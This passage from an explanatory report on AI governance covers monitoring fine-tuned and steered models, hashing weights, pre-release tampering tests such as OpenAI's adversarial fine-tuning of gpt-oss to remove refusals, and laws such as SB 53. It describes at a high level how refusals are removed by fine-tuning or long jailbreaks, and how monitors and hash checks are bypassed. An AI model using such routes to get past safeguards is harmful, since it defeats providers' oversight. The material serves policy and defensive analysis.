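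Even at the better figure, most flagged jobs would be harmless if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would catch 56 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A provider could use the score to decide which jobs need a closer look, but not to reject customers automatically.

Customers who upload a finished LoRA adapter are a harder problem, because the provider receives two matrices and no training data. Without the data, the agent's results were 1.4% with questions alone and 19.4% with the benchmark alone, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the problem is.

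Audits also have to be repeated after further training, because a clean result for one version of a model doesn't cover the next. The fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built behaved well until one more step of harmless training. Probes need retesting too, because fine-tuning can change the activation patterns they detect. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because these patterns also differ between models.

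OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations new to the service on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring fine-tuned models even after it stops selling fine-tuning.

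### Unchanged weights and rules about access

To check that nobody has altered a weight file, a company can compute the file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A matching hash shows that the stored weights are unchanged, but it can't show how the model will behave with a particular prompt, because the prompt's implicit weight change doesn't alter the file.

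An operator can save a steering vector into a layer's bias, which changes the hash of the weights file, or have a program add the same vector to the same layer while the model runs, which produces the same answers without changing the hash. To know which system is running, an auditor therefore has to check the adapters, steering vectors, system prompt, sampling settings and program code as well as the weights. For models with test-time training, the weights in use can also differ from those in the file.

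The equivalences also weaken one argument for restricting fine-tuning while allowing very long prompts, which is that only fine-tuning changes the weights. A prompt has the effect of a weight change at every token, and a long prompt full of examples can overcome refusals. Providers have other, stronger reasons for treating the two differently.

A user who relies on a long jailbreak has to send it, and pay for it, in every new conversation. A fine-tuned model keeps its new behaviour across conversations and can show it to users who don't know how it was trained. Fine-tuning can also teach skills that prompts may be unable to bring out. When a prompt causes a harmful answer, both appear in the same record. After fine-tuning, the request may look ordinary, and the cause may be in a dataset that the customer uploaded months earlier.

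Despite these differences, text isn't always the safer channel. A document in a company's shared database can enter thousands of conversations and stay there for years, while a customer might use a fine-tuned model for one afternoon and then delete it. A rule based on how long a change lasts, whom it affects and what the provider can see would treat both cases more sensibly than one based only on whether the weights changed.

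A change to a hosted model can affect users only through the model's activations and output, so monitoring those covers every way of changing the model, while screening training data covers only fine-tuning. This is a good reason to put output classifiers and activation probes in place first, provided that someone also measures their error rates on steered and fine-tuned models.

### Before releasing the weights

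Classifiers and probes are separate from the model, even when a developer publishes them together, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. The developer can't see this happen, suspend an account or withdraw the copy. Casper and colleagues therefore exclude these tools from their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

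Most of the remaining safeguards apply before release. Casper and colleagues list filtering the training data, tamper-resistant training, and tests in which the developer attacks its own model. They also suggest releasing in stages. A developer might offer the model through its own servers for some months, see how people use it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. After release, researchers can still trace which models descend from which, but this helps them understand misuse more than prevent it.

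Developers haven't always tested their models against tampering before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks. OpenAI accepted in the gpt-oss model card that a proper assessment has to include the changes an attacker could feasibly make to the model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers played the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to do this.

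The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed about the same. Next they trained it for biology, using specialised datasets and a web browser, and for cybersecurity, using hacking competitions. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored above human experts. Testing only the released model would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from it. On other tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the trained model still did worse than experts.

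OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with o3, an OpenAI model below the company's "High" risk threshold. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, where it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was usually the strongest open-weight model in biology. On most tests, though, an existing open model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss.

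The researchers didn't give the competing models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But comparing new models with existing open ones lets each release raise the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could all pass while the total risk grew considerably. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, as long as the developer doesn't move it.

Such a test also measures only what attackers can do when it is run. People can still download gpt-oss years later and train it further with better methods, more data and cheaper computers. A developer who plans to publish weights should leave some safety margin for this, because it can't take the weights back if a later test gives a worse result.

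### Legal duties

Current rules for frontier models barely distinguish between prompts, steering and fine-tuning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. For the most capable models, it calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The safeguards must also suit the way the company releases the model, so a developer who publishes weights can't rely on a filter that users can remove. Companies must protect the weights from theft until they publish or delete them.

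California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, but will give developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to a November 2026 article by The Paypers. Neither law sets different tests for chat services and open releases.

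SB 53 treats weights specially in one place, its list of critical safety incidents, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, that lead to death or injury. A jailbreak prompt that led to the same injury wouldn't be a change to the weights in the ordinary legal sense, even though a weight change could reproduce the prompt's effect exactly. The developer would have to report it only if it fell under another heading, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
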